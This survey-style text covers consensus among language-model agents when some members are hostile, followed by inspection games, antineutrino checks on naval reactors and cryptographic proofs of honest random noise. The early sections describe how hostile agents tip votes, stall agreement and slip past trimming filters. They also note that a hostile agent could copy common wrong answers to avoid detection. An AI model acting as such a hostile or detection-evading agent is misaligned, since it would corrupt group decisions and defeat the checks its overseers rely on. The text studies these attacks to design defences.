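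Disagreement among honest agents can also give hostile members the deciding votes, as Xu and colleagues found in their own protocol. Five of eight honest agents voted "insufficient evidence" and three voted "support". Two hostile agents also voted "support", tying the vote 5–5, and the published tie-break rule made the verdict "support". The protocol then issued a valid certificate for a verdict that most honest agents had rejected.

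This group of ten exceeds the classical minimum of seven for two hostile members. Xu and colleagues fixed the flaw by no longer accepting ties. But in a plain majority vote, adding a third hostile agent would give the hostile side a 6–5 win, even though a group of eleven with three hostile members still meets the classical condition. The classical guarantee allows this because it determines the result only when all honest members start with the same value.

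### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on one of these. No agent gains from any particular choice. In each round, every agent proposes a number with a short justification, reads the others' proposals and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result.

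Simple programs could succeed after one exchange, for example by all adopting the lowest number. Groups of language-model agents succeeded in only 41.6% of runs, even without a hostile member. The agents ran Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two fairly small open models, in groups of 4, 8 or 16.

| Groups without a hostile agent | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all groups | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, all groups | 67.4 |
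| Qwen3-14B, warned that hostile agents may be present | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, no mention of hostile agents | 75.4 |
| Both models, groups of 4 | 46.6 |
| Both models, groups of 16 | 33.3 |

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. A single hostile agent made the success rate collapse, although a group of nine is well above the classical minimum of four for tolerating one hostile member. The honest agents mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result. The rules forced the hostile agents to send everyone the same message, so they caused these failures without telling different agents different things, the trick that makes the classical condition necessary. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in another agreement game, where one hostile member alongside three honest agents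 cut the agreement rate from 46% to 14%.

Failure to agree is only weak evidence that a group has a hostile member, because honest groups often fail too. Honest groups of Qwen3-14B agents that had received the warning failed about 41% of the time. At that rate, if one group in ten contains a hostile agent and such groups always fail, one failure raises the probability of a hostile member from 10% to only 21%.

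Berdoz and colleagues tested one hostile strategy with two models from the same family, using 25 runs per setting. Their results show that the classical guarantee doesn't automatically hold for a group of language-model agents, but provide little evidence about how often larger models would fail.

### Discarding extreme values

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a growing number of hostile ones. Their agents used Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. With 15 honest agents, the classical condition holds for up to seven hostile ones, but the groups often failed well below that number. This is consistent with the theory, which proves only that some procedure reaches agreement when the condition holds.

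More rounds didn't help either. Exact agreement requires at least B + 1 rounds of messages when B agents are hostile, so six hostile agents require at least seven rounds. Groups with six hostile agents failed in every trial, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Anand and Pappas then placed a fixed filter, taken from classical research, in front of each honest agent's model. Like the payment rules in the previous section, it runs as ordinary code outside the model. In each round:

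1. The code collects the proposals from all members.
2. It sorts them from lowest to highest.
3. It removes the f lowest and the f highest, where f is the number of hostile members the group wants to tolerate.
4. The language model sees only the remaining proposals and chooses its next number.

Suppose five honest agents propose 18, 20, 21, 23 and 26, and two hostile agents propose 0 and 50. With f = 2, the filter removes 0, 18, 26 and 50, so every honest agent sees only 20, 21 and 23. If both hostile agents propose 22 instead, their numbers survive the filter but cannot pull the group outside the range of the honest proposals.

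This holds whenever at most f members are hostile. If a hostile number survives, the filter has removed f numbers that are no higher. At most f − 1 of those can be hostile, so at least one is honest. The same argument applies to the removed numbers that are no lower, so every surviving number lies between two honest ones or equals one of them.

The filter restored agreement in almost every trial. The table shows the percentage of trials in which all honest agents agreed. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are.

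| Temperature | 2 hostile, no filter | 2 hostile, filter | 4 hostile, no filter | 4 hostile, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, so small differences between them mean little, but the overall improvement is too large to be chance. It does depend on the hostile agents being easy to filter out. Anand and Pappas told them to push towards the ends of the range, which the filter removes, and didn't tell them about the filter. The filter kept working with more hostile agents than the theory allows, which suggests that these agents were far from the worst case. An adaptive attacker would propose numbers inside the honest agents' range.

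Even with no hostile agent present, the filter with f = 6 raised the agreement rate from 60% to 100%. Removing six numbers from each end of a list of 15 leaves only three, so part of the benefit probably came from showing every agent the same few numbers.

The classical proof of convergence also assumes that each member combines the remaining numbers by a fixed formula, such as an average. A language model can propose any number, so the filter worked well in tests with these agents, but convergence is not guaranteed. A fixed formula would restore the guarantee, but in this task it would leave the model with nothing to do. In a second network, where agents heard from only some of the others, the filter added little because the honest agents usually agreed without it.

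### From numbers to written answers

Written answers have no highest or lowest value, so a filter has to rank them another way. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which each agent scores the others' answers itself. The agent discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer.

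Lee and colleagues compared this with CP-WBFT, an older method in which agents report their own confidence. The test used seven agents, all connected to one another: four strong, two weak but honest, and one hostile agent that always claimed full confidence. On 100 maths problems, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50% under CP-WBFT, but only to 78% under the new method.

The attack exploited the specific weakness of CP-WBFT. An attacker who writes persuasive wrong answers would test the new method harder, since a high-scoring answer passes the filter whether or not it is true. Lee and colleagues also count the weak agents as Byzantine whenever they err, because the other agents can't tell an honest mistake from a lie.

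Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, have a separate group of evaluators score the answers. Their system, DecentLLMs, takes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores for each answer (the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores) and selects the answer with the best result. On 100 multiple-choice questions it was right 71 times, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods in which members vote on a leader's proposal. However, Jo and Park assumed where the leader's answer would rank among all the answers instead of running full versions of those two methods.

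In a single worked example, Jo and Park added hostile evaluators to eight honest ones. The system chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators, but with seven it chose the hostile agent's answer, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. This was probably because the hostile evaluators all gave identical scores while the honest ones disagreed, which pulled the median towards the hostile side. Jo and Park warn that widely varying honest scores make the system vulnerable.

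The paper describes and tests a system. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, cites it as a proof that language-model agents need new verification methods that tolerate varying outputs, but it contains no such proof. Its one example of failure is consistent with Chu's claim but can't establish it.

### Voting and shared mistakes

A majority vote is the simplest way to combine answers. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question and each errs 5% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least three of them err:

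10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

If one of the five agents always votes for the wrong answer, two errors among the other four make the majority wrong. The probability of a wrong majority rises to 1.4%, twelve times as high as with five honest agents but still lower than a single honest agent's error rate. With two hostile agents, one error among the other three is enough, and the majority is wrong 14% of the time.

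Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, base a commercial system on the first of these calculations. They also give a formula for errors that are not independent. With probability ρ all voters are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently, so the majority errs with probability

(1 − ρ) × 0.12% + ρ × 5%

Patel and colleagues put the correlation ρ at about 0.08 for models from different families and 0.4 for copies of one model. With these values, their formula gives error rates of about 0.5% and 2.1%, roughly 4 and 18 times the rate for independent voters. Yet they report an error rate of 0.11% for five voters from different families. They also claim that a group of 11 voters could make only 3.4 errors per million even with a correlation of 0.99, but their formula gives an error rate of almost 5%.

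Adding voters helps less and less when their errors are correlated. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), N voters with a correlation of ρ between their votes are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.4, five voters count as 1.9 and a thousand as fewer than 2.5. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) similarly notes that correlated errors keep the uncertainty of the vote above zero, however many voters take part.

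Even separate runs of one model have correlated errors, because some questions are harder than others. Voting across many runs removes nearly all the errors if the model has a 5% chance of error on every question, but none if it always fails on the same 5% of questions.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if their errors were random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

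Two tests of voting fit this pattern. In *SLMJury* (2026), where models judge whether answers are correct, the best panel of three reached 89.61% accuracy, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. Shared errors may explain the vote's lower score, but weaker models can also outvote a stronger one.

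Using identical copies of a model with the same seed makes a hostile member easier to detect, because any difference between their outputs reveals a fault. But the copies also make the same mistakes. Different models can correct some of those mistakes, but they also disagree when none of them is hostile, so a hostile member can go unnoticed.

Matching mistakes are also poor evidence that two members are working together. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A hostile member could vote correctly on easy questions and choose the most common wrong answer on hard ones, and its record would look like an ordinary model's.

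## Inspectors with fewer visits than opportunities to cheat

Agents in a group can read every answer the others give, but an arms inspector may see a factory on only a few days a year, and its owner can cheat on the rest. Dresher (1962) studied this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for RAND, an American research institute. In his model, the inspector may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests.

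In an inspection game, the inspector has m visits to use over n periods. The inspected party, or operator, has agreed to follow a rule but may gain by breaking it, and chooses when to do so. The operator counts the inspector's visits, so it always knows how many are left. In the simplest version, the operator breaks the rule at most once, and the inspector catches it only by visiting in the same period.

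### Two periods and one visit

Suppose there are two periods and one visit. The operator gets 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for complying throughout. The inspector's payoffs are the negatives of these.

In the second period, if the inspector has already used its visit, the operator can violate safely and gets 1. If the visit is still available, the inspector will use it, so the operator complies and gets 0. The table shows the operator's total payoff for each combination of first-period choices.

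| First period | Operator complies | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | 1 | −1 |
| Inspector stays away | 0 | 1 |

If the inspector visits first with probability p, the operator averages p by complying at first and (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p by violating at once. These averages are equal when p = 1/3, and any other p lets the operator average more than 1/3. If the operator violates first with probability q, it averages 1 − 2q when the inspector visits first and q when the inspector stays away, so its best choice is q = 1/3. The game is therefore worth 1/3 to the operator. When both play this way, the operator gets away with a violation 4/9 of the time, is caught 1/9 of the time, and complies throughout the remaining 4/9.

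If the operator can see visits, the inspector should not choose the period by tossing a fair coin. The operator would comply in the first period, cheat in the second only if the visit had already happened, and average ½. If the operator can't see visits, a fair coin is the right choice and holds the operator's average to zero. When the inspector plays the best strategy in each case, seeing visits raises the operator's average from zero to 1/3. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, treat this visibility as a basic difference between models, because an operator can observe an on-site visit but perhaps not remote surveillance.

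### More periods and more violations

Longer games reduce to the same kind of table. Let V(n, m) be the operator's average gain with n periods and m visits left. If the operator complies, the game continues as V(n − 1, m − 1) after a visit and as V(n − 1, m) without one. If it violates, it gets −1 or 1 as before. The operator can violate safely when no visits are left, so V(n, 0) = 1, and it complies when the inspector can visit in every period, so V(n, m) = 0 for m ≥ n. Solving the shortest games first and working up gives

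V(n, m) = C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. For two periods and one visit this is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. The next table applies the formula to a year of 12 monthly periods.

| Visits in 12 months | Chance of a visit in the first month | Operator's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 41% | 0.18 |
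| 9 | 49% | 0.01 |

The inspector uses its visits slowly at first, because an unused visit still deters the operator. If it has only one visit, it chooses each of the first 11 months with probability 1/13 and the last month with probability 2/13.

An operator may also cheat more than once, for example by stealing nuclear material a little at a time until it has enough for a bomb. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) allows any number of violations, each with its own reward. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation, but the operator keeps the rewards from earlier ones.

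Von Stengel proves that the inspector's best visiting probabilities depend only on the numbers of periods and visits left, even though the inspector doesn't learn what happened in the periods without a visit. With three periods and one visit, the inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/4, whether the operator plans one violation or two of equal value. Planning a second violation changes only the operator's behaviour, raising its probability of violating in the first period from 1/4 to 5/12.

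The result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to its reward. Suppose that a first theft is worth 1 and a second, which completes a bomb, is worth 10, but the penalty for each is 1. After one period without a visit, the inspector has one visit left for the remaining two periods. It should visit in the next period with probability 33% if no theft has occurred and 48% if one has, but it can't know whether one has.

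### Announcing the odds

In the games so far, the inspector benefits whenever it catches a violation. In practice, the inspector would rather have compliance, because even a detected violation means that the agreement has failed. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, showed how an inspector can use this. He assumed that the inspector can announce its mixed strategy in advance, while the operator can't openly threaten to violate the agreement because it has promised to comply.

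In a variant of the earlier game with two periods and one visit, the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and ½ from one it catches. Without an announcement, the inspector still visits in the first period with probability 1/3, because that probability depends on the operator's payoffs, which haven't changed. The operator now violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average.

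If the inspector commits publicly to the same 1/3, the operator does equally well by violating at once or waiting. The inspector can make waiting the better choice by committing to 34%, which gives the operator 0.34 for waiting and 0.32 for violating. The operator then complies in the first period and violates in the second only if the inspector has already used the visit. The chance of a violation falls from 7/9 to about 1/3, and the inspector's average loss falls from 2/3 to about 1/3. The operator averages about 1/3 either way. Von Stengel extends the result to many periods and violations, and finds that the operator complies as long as any visits remain.

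The commitment works only if the operator believes it. If the operator is certain to comply in the first period, the inspector would do better to save its visit for the second. An operator who expects the inspector to wait will violate in the first period, as will any operator who thinks the real probability of a visit is below 1/3.

As with any mixed strategy, the record is weak evidence about that probability. An operator would need to watch about 320 two-period games to tell a rate of one third from one quarter with 5% errors in both directions. Von Stengel instead imagines a roulette wheel with odds that the operator can verify. (Proving that a particular draw was honest is a separate problem, which cryptography can address.)

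Even a credible commitment stops deterring violations once the inspector has used all its visits. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspection, using a public random device, instead of a fixed number of visits. If every period had the same chance of a visit and the penalty were nine times the gain from a violation, a 10% chance would be enough to deter one, and the operator would never reach a period when it knew it could cheat safely.

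### When the test makes mistakes

Real inspectors can visit at the right time and still miss a violation. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang describe a one-period game in which a visit detects a violation only some of the time. If visits detect half as many violations, the inspector needs to visit twice as often to deter cheating. For example, if the fine is three times the gain from cheating, an inspector who detects every violation needs to visit in 25% of cases, and one who detects half needs to visit in 50%. An inspector who detects fewer than a quarter can't deter cheating even by visiting every time.

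False alarms cause a different problem because they also punish operators who comply. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, supposes that the operator gains d from an undetected violation, loses b from a detected one and loses f from a false alarm. If the inspector always tests, with false alarm rate α and miss rate β, the operator does better to comply when

β < (b − fα) / (b + d)

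The more often compliance leads to a false alarm, the fewer missed violations the inspector can tolerate. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* points out that inspection is hard to treat as a zero-sum game because both sides want to avoid false alarms.

If the inspector may skip the test, the operator won't always comply. If it did, testing would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would stop testing, and the operator could then cheat undetected. In equilibrium, the inspector randomizes whether to test and the operator randomizes whether to violate. Avenhaus's formula for the operator's violation rate implies that the ratio of false alarms to true ones equals the inspector's gain from detecting a violation divided by its loss from a false alarm. If the gain is ten times the loss, only one alarm in 11 is true. A more accurate test reduces violations but doesn't change this ratio.

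Avenhaus also lets the inspector commit to testing every time and announce its false alarm rate. For a given test, accepting more false alarms reduces the chance of missing a violation, so a high enough rate makes the operator comply. Suppose a violation shifts a measurement by one standard deviation of the noise, and the operator's payoff is 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and −½ for a false alarm. The lowest false alarm rate that deters violations is then about 19%, at which the test would miss 45% of them. Since the operator always complies, every alarm is false, but the inspector has to keep acting on alarms or the operator will have no reason to comply.

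A violator may also be able to choose a method that is hard to detect. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends statistical hypothesis testing to cover this case. As Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe the paper's solution, the inspector fixes the false alarm rate and chooses the test with the lowest miss rate against the violator's best method.

### Checking a submarine without going aboard

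The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state without nuclear weapons to take highly enriched uranium out of international inspection and use it as submarine fuel. Inspectors want to confirm that the reactor is still in the submarine, but navies don't want them aboard. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (Cogswell and Huber, 2021) proposes checking from outside. A reactor emits antineutrinos even after it shuts down. These particles pass straight through the hull, and only another reactor could fake the signal.

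Cogswell and Huber assume that a submarine spends two months in port after each four-month patrol. In that time, a one-ton detector 5 metres from a new reactor would record about 108 antineutrinos after the first patrol, along with 25 background events. Inspectors could also use the count to estimate roughly how much power the reactor had produced, and so how far the submarine had travelled. To keep this secret, the navy may place the detector anywhere from 5 to 7.1 metres away without telling the inspectors where it is. The signal at 7.1 metres is half as strong as at 5 metres.

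The inspectors raise an alarm if the estimated signal is too weak for a reactor to be present. The goal, taken from the International Atomic Energy Agency, is to detect 90% of removals with a false alarm rate of 5%. As the inspectors don't know the distance, they have to allow for the worst case both when they set the threshold and when they estimate the signal. A navy that has removed a reactor can exploit this by choosing the arrangement that makes an alarm hardest to trigger. (Cogswell and Huber describe this as forcing the threshold as high as possible. In their test, however, an alarm means that the estimate is at or below the threshold, so a low threshold is what reduces detection.)

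For a submarine berthed alone, a detector of around 100 kilograms meets the goal at every distance Cogswell and Huber considered. Two submarines side by side are much harder to check, even with a detector for each. Some antineutrinos from the neighbour's reactor reach the inspected submarine's detector, and inspectors may be unable to rule out that they came from a reactor in the inspected submarine. The table gives the lowest detection probability for each arrangement in one of Cogswell and Huber's examples.

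| Inspected submarine's detector | Neighbour's detector | Lowest chance of detecting a removal |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | 93% |
| Near | Far | 98% |
| Far | Far | 31% |
| Far | Near | 4% |

A navy that had removed a reactor would choose the last arrangement. The 4% detection rate is no better than raising alarms at random 5% of the time. In the same example, inspectors who assumed the correct distances would detect nearly every removal, so the low rate comes from keeping the distances secret.

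One remedy is to use a larger detector for each submarine, weighing one to two tons. Another is to check each submarine alone at a separate berth. One detector of about a ton could then serve a whole fleet. It would need six days of measurement after a submarine's first patrol and about a day from the third patrol onwards. The navy would have to keep other submarines at least 20 metres away during the measurement.

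These figures come from calculations and simulations, not from a trial with a submarine. Cogswell and Huber assumed 25 background events, but their estimates ranged from about 2 to 100, and nobody had yet tested how well their type of detector suppresses one part of the background.

If navies removed a reactor before one check in 1,000, an alarm from a check that met the goal would mean only a 1.8% chance that a reactor had been removed. Inspectors would therefore need a further check before accusing anyone.

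### What the inspector has to know

An inspector has to know the operator's payoffs to calculate the right probability of visiting in the first period. In the two-period game, that probability is 1/3 if the operator loses as much by being caught as it gains from a successful violation. If the operator loses nothing by being caught, the inspector should visit in the first period half the time. An inspector who keeps to 1/3 in that case lets the operator get an average payoff of 2/3 by violating at once, compared with 1/2 against the correct probability. The operator's payoffs are hard to establish because nobody can measure, for example, how much a government fears sanctions. The foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book calls such payoffs "political parameters", in contrast to technical ones such as detection probabilities, which engineers can measure.

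Ticket checks on public transport have simpler payoffs, since fares and fines are public. Avenhaus calculates that an inspector should check passengers with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, for example 5% for a fare of €3 and a fine of €60. In equilibrium, the fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks. Munich checked passengers at roughly the rate this formula gives, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognised and avoided the inspectors, and that the inspectors took too little account of differences between passengers and times of day. The shortfall could also mean that more passengers were honest than the model assumes.

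The models also assume that operators know the odds and maximise their payoffs. Kolokoltsov and colleagues instead model a large population in which people copy others who seem to be doing better, and they add social norms. Arms control officials have objected to the assumption that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that showing that compliance is an equilibrium requires asking what the state would gain by cheating.

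Dresher's inspector can catch a violation only while it is happening, but a theft of uranium can be detected later because the uranium is still missing. Avenhaus therefore also models a facility where a thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to find any theft. Visits during the year mainly shorten the time before a theft is detected, and the payoffs depend on that time.

Inspecting many places at once makes the calculation harder. *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2024) studies where to put a limited number of unreliable detectors on a network of gas pipelines. Even when the attacker's probabilities are known, finding the best positions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network. The paper gives faster methods that come within a provable distance of the best solution. In its model, detectors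 can miss an attack but never raise a false alarm.

All these inspectors know where a violation could occur. *Inspection games in arms control*, a 1996 survey, lists the perceived failures of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Iraq and North Korea among the challenges that shaped later research. Before 1991, Iraq ran part of its secret nuclear weapons programme at undeclared sites that no inspector was scheduled to visit.

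## Proving that random noise was drawn honestly

An inspector who announces a 34% chance of a visit has to convince the operator that the odds are real, and checking them against the record of past visits could take hundreds of games. With cryptography, the inspector can instead prove that each draw followed the announced odds. Much of the research on such proofs concerns organisations that add random noise to the figures they publish.

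### Noise as an alibi

Exact statistics can reveal facts about individuals. If a clinic reports 130 patients with a disease on Monday and 131 on Tuesday, and only one person registered in between, anyone who knows that person learns the diagnosis. Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise, so that one person's data can change the probability of any published result only slightly. For any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one person, a publishing method M must satisfy

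Pr[M(X) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ T] + δ

for every set of results T. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy and require more noise.

*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2023) points out that the noise also lets a dishonest data holder hide tampering. In a vote on pizza toppings, for example, whoever counts the votes could leave some out to help pineapple win and blame any discrepancy on the noise. The holder can't be asked to reveal the noise, because anyone could then subtract it and recover the exact count. Honest publishers can face suspicion too. In 2021 Alabama sued over the use of differential privacy in the US census, citing the inaccuracies it causes.

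Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and the holder secretly adds 5 to the count. An auditor who later learns the true count can calculate the total error but not how much of it was noise. The best test with equal error rates is to accuse the holder when the error exceeds 2.5, halfway between 0 and 5. The auditor then wrongly accuses an honest holder about 40% of the time and clears a dishonest one equally often. If the holder makes many releases with independent noise, the auditor needs about 44 of them to bring both error rates down to 5%.

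Many decisions depend on a single count, such as a vote that takes place once. Publishing that count 44 times with fresh noise would undo much of the privacy, because anyone could average the releases and reduce the noise to a standard deviation of about 1.5. An outsider who doesn't know the true count still couldn't detect the shift, because a true count of 1,000 with a hidden shift of 5 produces the same releases as a true count of 1,005 with no shift.

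The figure of 44 also depends on the noise being independent. Sun and He (2025) warn in *VDDP* that servers can generate correlated noise or draw it from the wrong distribution while appearing to follow the rules.

### Coins that are fair but secret

In Biswas and Cormode's protocol, the holder proves that it generated the noise correctly without revealing the noise. The noise is the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. For example, 400 tosses give noise with a standard deviation of 10, and readers can subtract the average of 200 heads. Nobody could check private tosses, and public tosses would reveal the noise, so the protocol combines a private choice with a public coin for each toss.

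It needs three cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides a value, and the sender can't change the value afterwards. The protocol uses Pedersen commitments, which seal a number x with the help of a random number r:

Com(x, r) = g^x h^r

Here g and h are public values, chosen so that nobody can feasibly find which power of g equals h. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, so a verifier can add the numbers without opening the commitments.

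The second tool is a joint coin toss, based on Manuel Blum's method for two people who don't trust each other to toss a coin by telephone. Each party chooses a random number, and they exchange commitments before revealing their choices. For example, if they choose 7 and 6 from the numbers 0 to 9, they add them to get 13 and keep the last digit, 3. A last digit from 0 to 4 counts as 0, and one from 5 to 9 counts as 1. If either party chooses at random, the result is fair, because the other had to commit without knowing that choice. The real protocol does the same with much larger numbers.

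The third tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The holder uses it to show that a sealed number is 0 or 1 without showing which.

With a single data holder and 400 coins, the protocol works as follows:

1. Each person publishes a commitment to their answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no, and proves that it is one of the two. They send the holder the answer and the random number that opens the commitment.
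2. The holder chooses 400 private bits, each 0 or 1. It publishes a commitment to each bit and proves that it contains a 0 or a 1.
3. The holder and the verifier jointly toss 400 public coins.
4. Wherever the public coin is 1, the holder flips its private bit. Otherwise it leaves the bit alone.
5. The holder adds up the answers and the final bits. It publishes the total and a number that opens the combined commitment.
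6. The verifier flips the same sealed bits, by dividing a commitment to 1 by each of them. It then multiplies all the commitments together and checks that the result matches the published total.

(In the paper, the opening number in step 5 is the sum of all the random numbers. For the check to work, the holder has to subtract those that belong to flipped bits.)

The public coins make the final bits fair even if the private bits are not. If the holder sets its private bits to 1 with probability 0.9, each final bit is 1 with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = ½. If it sets them all to 1, the final bits are still fair, but anyone who guesses this can calculate the noise from the public coins. The public coins therefore protect the count's accuracy, and the private bits protect privacy. The holder must commit to its private bits before seeing the public coins, because otherwise it could choose private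 bits that make every final bit 1.

The holder could now add 5 to the total only by opening the combined commitment to a different number, which is infeasible. The verifier can catch even a shift of 1 in a single release without knowing the true count.

### What the protocol assumes and costs

The guarantee holds only against parties with limited computing power. Biswas and Cormode prove that no protocol of this type can withstand both a holder and a verifier with unlimited power. They rely on an earlier result about two parties tossing a coin jointly. If every function that is easy to compute is also easy to reverse, then for either side of the coin, one of the two parties can make that side come up about 71% of the time.

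The protocol also doesn't stop a party from quitting. Biswas and Cormode don't count this as a breach, because the other parties notice and ignore the output. But the holder knows the noise before it publishes the total, so if it can blame a technical fault and start again, it can discard noise it dislikes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a holder that restarts once whenever the noise is below average raises the published count by about 4 on average, and the final run passes every check. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on what happens after a failed run.

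Lotteries have a similar problem, since someone may profit from blocking a draw or learning the result early. *Economically Viable Randomness* (Yakira, Grayevsky and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme in which participants generate the random number together and put down deposits. Anyone who learns the number too soon can report this and collect a reward from the deposits. Under certain conditions, following the rules is an equilibrium that withstands coalitions as well as individuals. One condition is a limit on the prize money. Another is that no participant's coins, including those held elsewhere, exceed a third of all deposits. This second condition is hard to check when one person can register several times.

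Biswas and Cormode measured the computing time for a count of a million people with 262,144 coins.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Holder proves that its private bits are 0 or 1 | 6.6 |
| Verifier checks these proofs | 6.7 |
| Joint coin tosses | 5.0 |
| Holder adds up the answers | 0.2 |
| Verifier checks the total | 0.3 |

The total is about 19 seconds, excluding network time. Nearly all of that time is spent on the coins, at about 0.07 milliseconds each, so the 400 coins in the example would take about 0.03 seconds. Halving ε requires four times as many coins. The paper gives two values of ε for this test, and neither agrees with its own formula, so the number of coins is a more reliable guide to the running time. Proving that a company ran a large language model correctly takes far longer, because counting is a much simpler computation.

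A single holder sees everyone's answers, so Biswas and Cormode also describe a version in which people split their answers among several servers, none of which can read them alone. Each server has to add the full amount of noise, because the others might reveal theirs to the verifier. With two servers, the standard deviation of the total noise rises from 10 to about 14. Mozilla has deployed two systems that split answers like this, Prio and Poplar, but a dishonest server in either could exclude an honest person's answer without detection. The public commitments prevent this, although checking each person's answer takes roughly ten times as long.

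Biswas and Cormode chose coin tosses because other common types of noise seemed much harder to verify. Sun and He have since developed a method for discrete Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than noise from coin tosses. They report that it produces proofs 50 to 4,000,000 times faster than existing methods. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) covers medians, where even the probabilities used in the draw depend on the private data, so they must stay secret.

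In some surveys, people add noise to their own answers before sending them, so they can cheat and blame the noise. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) addresses this with a method similar to the joint coin toss. Each person commits to an answer and a share of the randomness before receiving the server's share, then proves that the noisy answer follows from the committed answer and both shares.

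### Proving where a random number came from

The result of a lottery or an inspection draw can become public, unlike noise that protects privacy, so these draws can use a simpler tool called a verifiable random function (VRF). Its owner has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The owner uses the secret key to compute a random-looking number and a proof from any input, and anyone can check the proof with the public key. Each input has only one output with a valid proof, and nobody without the secret key can predict it.

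An inspector could use a VRF to make its stated 34% chance of visiting credible. The inspector would publish its public key in advance, use each period's date as the input, and visit whenever the output fell in the lowest 34% of the range. At the end of each period, it would publish the output and the proof so that the operator could check each decision.

A VRF's weakness is that the key and the input completely determine the output. Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifiable Random Sampling* that the owner of the key can share future outputs with an accomplice. A corrupt inspector could sell a year's visit dates in January, and every proof would still be valid. Someone who can influence the input can also try many inputs and submit the best, which is called grinding. If each input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a lottery, a player who can test 100 inputs first has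 about a 9.5% chance. Using dates as inputs prevents this, but the inspector could still try many keys before publishing one.

Yeoh and colleagues, who work at JPMorganChase, instead aim to prove that a sample came from a quantum computer and that nobody could have known it in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. A client uses the newest block of a blockchain, a public record that grows at regular intervals, to generate a set of quantum circuits (programs for a quantum computer). Nobody can know the circuits before the block appears.
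2. A provider runs the circuits on a quantum computer and posts the results to the blockchain before a deadline.
3. A verifier checks the circuits and the timing, and calculates a score for how well the results fit the circuits. It also checks that nobody posted an earlier response, which prevents the client from running several sessions and choosing the best.
4. The verifier combines the results with a secret random number to produce the final sample. The provider doesn't know this number when it posts the results, so it can't steer the outcome.

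The score works because each circuit produces some results more often than others. A perfect quantum computer scores about 1 on average, while guessing scores about 0. An ordinary computer could also score well by simulating the circuits, but the method assumes it can't simulate enough of them before the deadline. Running the method twice with the same input gives different samples, so grinding no longer works.

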